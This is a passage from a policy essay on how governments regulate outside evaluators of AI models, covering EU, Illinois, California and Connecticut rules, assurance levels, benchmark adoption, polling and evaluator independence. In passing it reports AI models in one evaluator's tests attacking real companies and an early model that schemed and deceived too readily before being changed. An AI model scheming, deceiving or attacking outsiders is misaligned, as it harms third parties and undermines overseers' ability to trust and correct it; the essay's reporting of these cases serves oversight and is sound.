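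Finally, the two sides should agree in advance who will contact and compensate any outsider their agents harm. The organisations affected by Irregular's tests had not agreed to be targets. When The Record reported on this in August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told any regulator.

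## What regulators require of evaluators and their tests

Irregular didn't need a licence to run the tests that went wrong in 2026, because nobody yet licenses AI evaluators. Several American states passed laws on outside evaluation that year, but the laws do quite different things. A government can use three separate powers:

- It can require developers to have an outsider test their models or check their safety practices.
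- It can decide which outsiders are qualified to do this.
- It can name the test.

In Britain, owners of most cars more than three years old have to get an annual inspection. The government authorises the garages that do it, and a public manual lists what they must check and what counts as a failure, so two garages should reach the same verdict on the same car. With AI, governments have started to require outside checks and to decide who may do them, but they have mostly left the choice of test to others.

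The table covers the main rules and proposals. Most of its American entries draw on a survey by Kalkar and colleagues, which describes the law as of October 2026.

| Rule | Status | Is an outside check compulsory? | Who decides which evaluators qualify? | Who chooses the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; developers choose whether to sign | For signatories, with exceptions | The developer, using the code's criteria | Developer and evaluator |
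| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, an annual audit from 2028 | The developer, using the Act's criteria | Developer and auditor |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | A state agency, using criteria due by 2028 | The evaluator proposes it |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Auditors have to register with the same agency from 2029 | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted 2026 | No | A state department, for up to five evaluators | Evaluators, working to risk standards the state sets |
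| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | The state attorney general | The evaluator, which also chooses the risks |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, every six months | The US Department of Commerce | CAISI, the American government institute, would develop evaluation frameworks |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | No, the companies made a voluntary pledge | The companies | The companies |

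### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in practice the most capable models. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators as well as run their own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk they test for, good information security, and a commitment to protect the developer's commercial secrets.

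A signatory doesn't need an external evaluator in two situations. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as a similar model the signatory has already assessed. Anthropic used much the same reasoning in its risk assessment of Claude Opus 5. The second is when the signatory searched early enough but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

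The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, since the alternative might be to delay a harmless model for months. But the shortage can also excuse a developer from outside testing. A developer that offers evaluators a week of access and strictly limits what they can publish may find that the best ones decline. The European AI Office would then have to decide whether the developer had made a real effort to find an evaluator.

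The code also requires "appropriate" access for evaluators, the undefined term that the three proposed access levels would make more precise.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual independent audit of large frontier developers. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets these conditions, whichever is later. Neither California's nor New York's law on frontier developers requires such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

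Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) misleadingly classifies the Act as a "testing requirement". The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and assess its internal controls, but doesn't have to test any models. An auditor could correctly find that a company had followed all its procedures without learning whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

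The Act can still give a test legal force indirectly, because large developers have to comply with the safety frameworks they write. Suppose a company commits in its framework to having SecureBio run the Virology Capabilities Test on every new model, then skips the test for one release. The auditor would have to report any material deviation from the framework, and the company would have to publish the report. A developer can therefore bind itself to a commercial benchmark that no legislator has named, but it can also drop the benchmark by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

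#### Who may do the audit

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. No official checks this beforehand, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor qualifies.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This would presumably stop Meta from hiring Scale AI, because Meta owns 49 percent of it. It wouldn't stop OpenAI from hiring Scale, even though Meta is OpenAI's rival. The rule also doesn't clearly cover an investor with shares in both the auditor and the developer. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so lawyers could argue about whether Accenture's work promoting Claude would prevent it from auditing Anthropic.

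The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the audit's result, but the developer can still look for an auditor it expects to write a favourable report.

#### What the auditor and the public see

Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer must publish. The Act doesn't mention access to the models, so an auditor that wanted to run its own tests would have to argue that a model counts as "materials". The developer can restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

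The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. Officials may therefore know little more than the public, although another clause keeps unredacted reports confidential if the state obtains them.

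### California will designate evaluators

California has taken almost the opposite approach from Illinois. It will decide which evaluators are qualified but doesn't require anyone to hire them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. The law creates a category of evaluator called an independent verification organisation (IVO), which a state agency has designated as having the expertise to assess AI risks.

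The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria. It has to consider whether an applicant can assess risks, employs enough experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. IVOs can charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

Applicants must also list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. A company that sells a benchmark could build its application around its own product. If the agency approved the application, the company would almost certainly tell customers, though another IVO could get approval with a completely different benchmark. The law requires the agency to state that publishing its criteria isn't an endorsement of any AI model, but it doesn't require a similar statement about benchmarks.

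Developers have a reason to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' bill history, *SB 813* (2026), describes much stronger protection in an early version, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing could show otherwise. Dropping this provision was probably wise, because nobody knew how well certification would predict safety, and the protection would have given developers a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier.

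Legislators also considered having the state write standards for assessing AI models. One version of the bill would have given this job to a new commission, and a California State Assembly analysis refers to audits under an "advanced safety standard". The final law instead requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards, with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's sponsor.

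#### The register of auditors

A companion law creates a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines the term as an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an evaluator that only measures what a model knows about virology probably won't have to register.

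Registered auditors can't take on an audit if a financial or business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't look for a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of this restriction would have stopped them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The shorter ban makes it easier to recruit auditors, but an auditor who hopes to join the company can wait until the report is finished.

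Registers are expensive to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The top of that range equals the reported budget of the American government institute that tests AI models. Being on a register also doesn't by itself show that an evaluator is good at testing models.

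### Connecticut, Congress and the White House

Connecticut's pilot comes closer to a common test. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the state's Department of Consumer Protection can select up to five IVOs, which assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. But if the standard requires only that a chatbot not help users make weapons, each IVO could test for this differently.

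The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also proposes checks twice a year. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct, and override some state AI laws.

Legal protection might encourage more firms to become evaluators, and it would let them publish unfavourable findings without fearing a lawsuit from the developer. It would also protect careless evaluators, since one that missed an obvious danger because it rushed the work would probably not have committed wilful misconduct.

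The Illinois Act lets developers comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, as long as that law also requires independent audits. Under such a law, one audit could satisfy both governments, which would help small evaluators that don't have the staff for two sets of paperwork.

Under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, companies pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but no official decides whether the one they choose is good enough. OpenAI, for example, chose the four organisations whose work it cited as support for its pledge. Kalkar and colleagues worry that endorsing self-regulation in this way will devalue independent verification. The accord may well have led to more outside scrutiny, but a company that disliked the results could end that scrutiny without breaking any law.

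Further compulsory rules are likely. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's laws lay the groundwork for audit requirements.

### How much confidence an audit provides

Auditors in Illinois will have to describe their methods and report whether a company has "substantially complied" with the Act, but they won't have to state how confident they are. Readers could easily treat a quick review of documents and a six-month investigation as equally strong evidence.

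In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. These are separate from the access levels, which describe what an evaluator can see.

| Level | What the auditor does | Is it possible yet? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice | A starting point for all frontier AI |
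| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | It is a near-term goal | For the companies closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | No | Research and trials |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | No | Research and trials |

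Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent working on its premises. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the monitoring policy and logs supplied by the company. At AAL-2, the auditor might choose which logs to read and interview the engineers who maintain the system. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to show that the company wasn't running agents on computers it had kept out of the records. That is very hard to prove, which helps explain why nobody can offer AAL-4 yet.

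A legislature could require an AAL-1 audit now and move the largest developers to AAL-2 after a few years. Until a law sets a level, auditors can state in their reports which level they used. This would be most useful when an audit finds no problems, because at AAL-1 that finding depends heavily on the company having told the truth.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and they want new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. A developer that releases a model every two months will release about six between annual audits in Illinois, and about three between the assessments in the FRONTIER AI Act. An annual audit may be frequent enough to check how a company makes decisions, but not to assess each new model.

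### What designation could test today

Kalkar and colleagues found that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist, so an agency that wants to license evaluators can't rely on certificates. The nearest international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (a company's procedures for handling AI), and a firm could meet it without ever having tried to elicit a dangerous answer from a model.

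Kalkar and colleagues suggest that agencies start with what they can verify now: the staff's technical skills, their knowledge of the subject and the organisation's written quality controls. Each designation should cover only a particular kind of work. SecureBio, for example, could be designated to run biology tests but not cyber-attack tests. A small evaluator might need only detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, while a large one would have to show more.

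These checks are necessary, but they favour applicants who are good at paperwork. Kalkar and colleagues also recommend proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, which analyse samples whose correct results the examiner already knows. Examiners can also slip such samples into a laboratory's ordinary work, so staff don't know when they are being tested.

An agency could test elicitation in a similar way. It could take ten copies of an open-weight model and train five of them in a harmless but unusual skill that they show only if someone prompts them well. Applicants would have to work out which five have it. Without the other five, an evaluator that reported a hidden ability in every model would get a perfect score. An applicant that guessed at random for each model would get at least eight right only about 5 percent of the time. The exam would catch most incompetent applicants,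 though it would be too short to rank the good ones.

Passing such an exam would show that an evaluator can apply a method, but not that the method supports the claims people base on it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate institutions to validate methods, and would make using validated methods a condition of designation once enough exist.

#### Supervision after designation

Designated evaluators also need supervision. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the agency review a mix of randomly selected, high-stakes and disputed evaluations, and suspend evaluators with serious or repeated failings from new work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

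California's agency will have to write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must account for "lapses in cybersecurity". If Irregular had been an IVO in the summer of 2026, the agency would have had good reason to review its status after models in its tests attacked real companies. But Irregular was testing models for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so suspending it would have left all three without one of their main cyber evaluators. An agency with few evaluators to choose from may hesitate to punish any of them.

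### Can a regulator adopt a private benchmark?

Governments often write private standards into law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which created the AI pilot, requires contractors who remove mould from homes to follow the fourth edition of a standard from the Institute of Inspection Cleaning and Restoration Certification, an industry body. A newer edition counts only after the state's consumer protection commissioner has approved it and posted a notice online.

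The mould rule names a document, specifies the edition and provides for updates. A law could treat an AI benchmark the same way, but the mould standard has important advantages. It is a professional standard, whereas most commercial benchmarks are products designed by one company. Contractors can also read it before they start work, which makes them better at removing mould, but a developer that reads a private test's questions may only get better at passing the test.

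#### Public access

The principle that people should be able to read the law they have to obey has already led to disputes over private standards. In 2023 a US appeals court allowed a nonprofit to provide free online access to standards that governments had made part of the law. In 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in access to certain European product standards.

A benchmark owner might worry that a court would force it to publish its questions, which would ruin the test. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing what the test measures, how the scoring works, the passing score and some retired questions, while keeping the current questions secret. Learners taking a driving theory test can likewise study the syllabus but don't see the exact questions in advance. A developer that failed would still need a way to challenge a wrong answer, perhaps by having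 an independent expert examine the disputed questions in confidence.

#### Fees and dependence on one supplier

The biggest developers could easily afford a licence. A $1 million fee would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need an audit in Illinois. The cost would matter more to academics who want to check the results and to small evaluators that want to offer the test. Before adopting a benchmark, a regulator could require that both groups get free or cheap licences.

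It could also cap the price for developers, because a company that owns a compulsory test has no competitors. Suppose an owner charges $200,000 while the test is optional and developers can buy a rival's test for about the same price. If a law makes the owner's test compulsory, the owner can raise the fee to $1 million without losing any customers.

A supplier may also close, lose its experts or change hands. Customers can quickly lose confidence in a supplier, as happened when Meta invested in Scale AI. A regulator would need the right to appoint someone else to run the test, and an independent custodian would need to hold an up-to-date copy of the questions and scoring code.

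In February 2025, four months before Meta bought a stake in Scale, the US AI Safety Institute made Scale its first approved outside evaluator. The two planned to develop tests that developers could take voluntarily, with the option of sharing the results with government institutes. By June, the institute had a new name and a new focus on serving industry.

The partnership survived in some form, but Scale didn't publish DualChem, its first benchmark with the institute, until October 2026, about 20 months after the announcement. Scale ran the test itself, so the results didn't depend on developers adopting it. The government could work with Scale through all these changes because no law depended on the test. If DualChem had been compulsory, Meta's rivals would have had to deal with a company that Meta partly owned.

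A regulator can avoid some of these problems by commissioning a test and owning it, as OpenAI did with 300 FrontierMath questions. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on evaluating chemical, biological and cyber risks. If the contract gives the regulator the questions and the right to change them, it can hire a different company to maintain the test later. The regulator would still need staff who understand the test well enough to notice when it stops working.

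#### Tests that age faster than laws

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 about 18 months before the first audits are due, so any benchmark named in the Act would have been at least that old when its use became compulsory. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it. A bill that relied on that recommendation could still have been under debate when OpenAI withdrew it.

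Connecticut's mould rule offers a partial solution, because the commissioner can approve a new edition without going back to the legislature. An AI regulator could have a similar power, along with a duty to review each test every six months and suspend any it finds broken. This would give officials a lot of influence over which company's product became compulsory, so they should have to publish their reasons and any conflicts of interest.

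### Naming methods instead of a test

Regulators can avoid most of these difficulties by specifying how to test and what to report, and letting evaluators choose the benchmark. For example, they could require evaluators to use the strongest realistic elicitation and to report refusals, costs and margins of error. Government testing guidance already covers much of this. Such a rule can remain useful after any one benchmark becomes outdated, and it lets evaluators compete to build better tests. It also prevents developers from preparing for a single test known in advance.

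Kalkar and colleagues propose several duties that would make this approach harder to abuse. Evaluators would record their plans before testing begins and justify any later changes, so they couldn't quietly drop a test that went badly. They would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question. They could also conclude that there was too little evidence, which would stop a developer from passing by withholding information.

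Illinois requires large developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Researchers could use these summaries to find missing details and conflicting scores automatically, though the Act doesn't specify which details each summary must contain.

The main argument for a fixed test is that regulators may be unable to compare developers without one. Suppose one IVO gives developer X's model 45 percent on its biology benchmark, and another gives developer Y's model 60 percent on a different one. Even if both reports are excellent, a regulator can't tell which model knows more about biology, because Y's model may have taken an easier test. If the law lets developers choose their evaluators, they also have an incentive to shop for a lenient one.

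A regulator could solve part of this problem by requiring every evaluator to also run its test on the same reference models, for example one weak and one strong open-weight model.

| Model | Score on the first IVO's test | Score on the second IVO's test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reference model | 30% | 40% |
| Strong reference model | 50% | 80% |
| Developer X's model | 45% | – |
| Developer Y's model | – | 60% |

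X's model is three-quarters of the way from the weak reference model to the strong one, while Y's is halfway. X's model therefore seems more capable, even though its score is lower. Each evaluator keeps its own questions, and no developer has to take a rival's test.

The comparison is only approximate, because a gap of ten points may mean different things at different places on the scale. On a small test, random variation could also reverse the result. The regulator would need more than two reference models and would have to replace them as the technology improved, testing old and new ones together for a while. It should also check whether the reference models rank in the same order on both tests. If they clearly don't, the tests probably measure different abilities, and the regulator shouldn't use them to compare X with Y.

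## What the public and business customers need from an evaluator

A regulator can employ specialists to check whether two tests measure the same thing. Members of the public mostly have to decide whether to believe the evaluator. A company that buys an AI product also has to work out whether the evaluator's results apply to how it will use the product.

### What the polls measure

A large majority of Americans support independent safety checks on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 adults, surveyed on 24–27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. In Verasight's *Americans want better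 AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89 percent backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

People who said yes in the Quinnipiac poll weren't necessarily asking for an outside tester, because a developer could test its own model against an independent standard. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked more directly about testing, and 72 percent said independent experts should do it.

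Support also looks less overwhelming when a poll offers an alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22 percent. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in the result.

Fathom has an even more direct interest, because it promotes IVOs and sponsored California's law on them, though it accepts no corporate donations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea and 17 percent a negative one. But Fathom describes an IVO as "independent" and "expert-led", qualities most people would like. It published the figures in December 2025, before any government had designated an IVO, so respondents could not have judged one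 by its work.

Fathom's next poll tested whether support held once people heard about the drawbacks. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), the consultancy Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February. Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* quotes some of the poll's wording, such as verification "even if it slows innovation". Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that verifiable standards remained a priority, but people were split on child safety. Some wanted verification before launch, while others preferred a faster launch with monitoring afterwards.

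The same poll found that people trusted independent experts and nonprofits to ensure guardrails more than they trusted technology companies, federal agencies or elected officials. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, most people wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People may want the government to require safety checks and independent experts to carry them out.

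None of these figures measures trust in an actual evaluator such as METR or SecureBio. An earlier survey suggests that people can want oversight without having anyone in mind to provide it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Of these, 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at least 6 out of 10. But when respondents were asked whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" such systems, their most common answer was "None of the above".

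Sargent and colleagues interpret this answer as having no opinion. Some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list, since it had no separate "don't know" option. The list also didn't include a nonprofit or an evaluator, and the question was about running AI systems rather than testing them.

A more useful survey would describe a real arrangement. Researchers could tell half the respondents only that an independent organisation had tested a model, and tell the other half also that the evaluator took no fee but got free use of the model, and that the developer could redact parts of its report. If trust were much lower in the second group, the high figures in other polls would partly reflect what people imagine when they hear the word "independent".

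### The survey on credible verification

Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) asked what makes verification credible. Kalkar and colleagues report that participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition. Participants considered IVOs most useful where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight fell short. They rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. Smith and her co-authors warn that an evaluator who sees only what a developer chooses to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

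Kalkar and colleagues call the people surveyed only "respondents" and "participants", which leaves open whether they were evaluators, officials or members of the public. This affects what the ranking means, because specialists can recognise expertise and would naturally put it first. Most other people can't recognise it, so they may rely more on things they can check, such as who chose the evaluator and whether it has ever published unfavourable findings about a client.

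### What a business customer needs

Businesses usually encounter AI in products whose vendors have added their own instructions, data, tools and filters to another company's model. A test of the model alone leaves out these additions and the people who will use the products.

*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested three language models on ten medical scenarios. When tested alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom used one of the models while the rest used any source they liked. The people with a model identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the others. Those with a model often left out details it needed or didn't act on a correct suggestion.

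The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a health service that had chosen one of the older models for its test score would have bought something that didn't help its patients.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want each finding to apply only within stated limits. An evaluator would have to review a finding when the vendor updated the model, and couldn't assume that it held for a different group of users. The table gives an example of these limits for an invented product that ranks job applicants.

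| What the report specifies | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The model released on 3 May, with the vendor's September instructions |
| Permitted use | Ranking applicants for warehouse jobs |
| Human decisions | A recruiter reads every application and decides whom to interview |
| Data | Application forms in English and Spanish |
| Controls | The vendor removes names, ages and addresses before the model sees a form |
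| Not tested | Other jobs, other languages and recorded interviews |

An employer that let the product reject people automatically would be outside this boundary, even if it used the same version. A company that used the same model only to draft emails might not need an outside evaluator.

Testing at this level requires information from both the developer, which knows how it trained the model, and the customer, which knows what happens when staff use the product. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside software company for data about its own system. The agency couldn't give state auditors complete and timely data, which delayed their audits. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share what an evaluator needs to test a customer's product. The customer would get the findings about its own use without seeing the developer's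 trade secrets.

Product tests are also harder to do well. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents introduces more sources of variation, and called the result "a mess". A customer can help by supplying real cases. Suppose an employer gives the evaluator 500 past applications that its best recruiters have already assessed, and the product makes a serious mistake on 20 of them. The error rate is 4 percent, plus or minus about 1.7 percentage points. Other employers can learn little from this figure, but it is much more useful to this employer than a general score for reasoning.

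#### Insurers

An insurer needs to know how often a product will fail in a customer's business and how much each failure will cost. A benchmark score provides neither number. The insurer also needs to know whether its customers are likely to have these failures at the same time.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops whose customer service agents all run on the same model, and each shop has a 1 percent chance per year of a costly failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. But if the only likely cause is a bad update to the shared model, it can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer. It would want to know which model each customer uses, whether the vendor can delay an update, and whether anyone retests the product before switching.

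### Do evaluators look for the wrong harms?

Evaluators and developers often come from the same social and professional circles. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers and warn of an ideological "monoculture". Evaluators also rely on a small group of funders. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff.

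People with the same outlook may test for the same harms. Kalkar and colleagues note that most American proposals for IVOs focus on catastrophes. They also cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or loss of control of a model. The threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A product that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would fall outside this definition.

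Evaluators elsewhere can have trouble getting their own concerns tested. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. But Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing tasks and setting the framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. Kenya got some of its concerns tested, but didn't gain the means to repeat the test when the next model came out.

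Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers have probably crossed with developers'. METR says its conflict of interest policy balances the skills it needs against potential bias. Reuel suggests having academics, government agencies and civil society groups do some of the evaluating.

Bloomfield's reply gives a reason why a virology evaluator might know people at OpenAI, but not why so much testing effort should go into virology. A specialist in catastrophic risk could reasonably answer that rare disasters deserve special attention and that existing regulators already deal with unfair hiring. That division of labour is defensible as long as those regulators actually test the products. It also means the public can't assume that someone has checked an "independently evaluated" product for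 every important harm.

### Do evaluators restrain developers?

Some AI safety campaigners think evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that it lets a company present itself as responsible while remaining free to ignore the results. They also think it puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because development continues unless an outsider can show that a particular model is dangerous. If the outsider finds nothing, or stays quiet to keep its access, the public may conclude there is nothing to worry about.

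The conditions of some tests support this criticism. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release but gave it four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio tested less than it had planned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

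Evaluators and their defenders answer that governments can't require tests that nobody knows how to run. Evaluators make it easier to pass a law later by developing methods and training staff now. They also inform legislators. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on 30 September 2026 at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. These are good reasons to have evaluators, but testimony is weak evidence of restraint unless a law follows, and Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028.

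#### Cases in which a developer changed its model

There is better evidence that outside findings affect individual models:

- In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic changed the model before launch. But it reported that its own tests had found similar problems, so it might have made the changes anyway.
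- Google made Gemini much less willing to promote mass violence after FAR.AI's findings, but the model was already public.
- OpenAI updated GPT-6.2 Astra before release after SecureBio reported that it rarely refused to help design DNA that would evade safety checks.

Critics who say that evaluation changes nothing are therefore wrong. SecureBio's case is the most convincing because OpenAI's earlier models had refused more often, and the improvement came after an outsider pointed out the problem. OpenAI's full production safeguards had blocked the requests all along, though, so the change added a second layer of protection.

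None of the three cases shows that an outside finding delayed a release. This could have happened in other cases, since a company may sometimes postpone a launch without saying why. But in these three, the developer decided whether to act on the evaluator's finding, and no rule required it to do so before releasing the model.

The cases do less to answer the complaint about a shared outlook, because scheming, incitement to violence and biological weapons are harms that AI safety researchers already look for. The Oxford study of medical advice better shows what other evaluators can add. It found a problem that tests of medical knowledge had missed, and it did not require negotiating early access because the models were already public.
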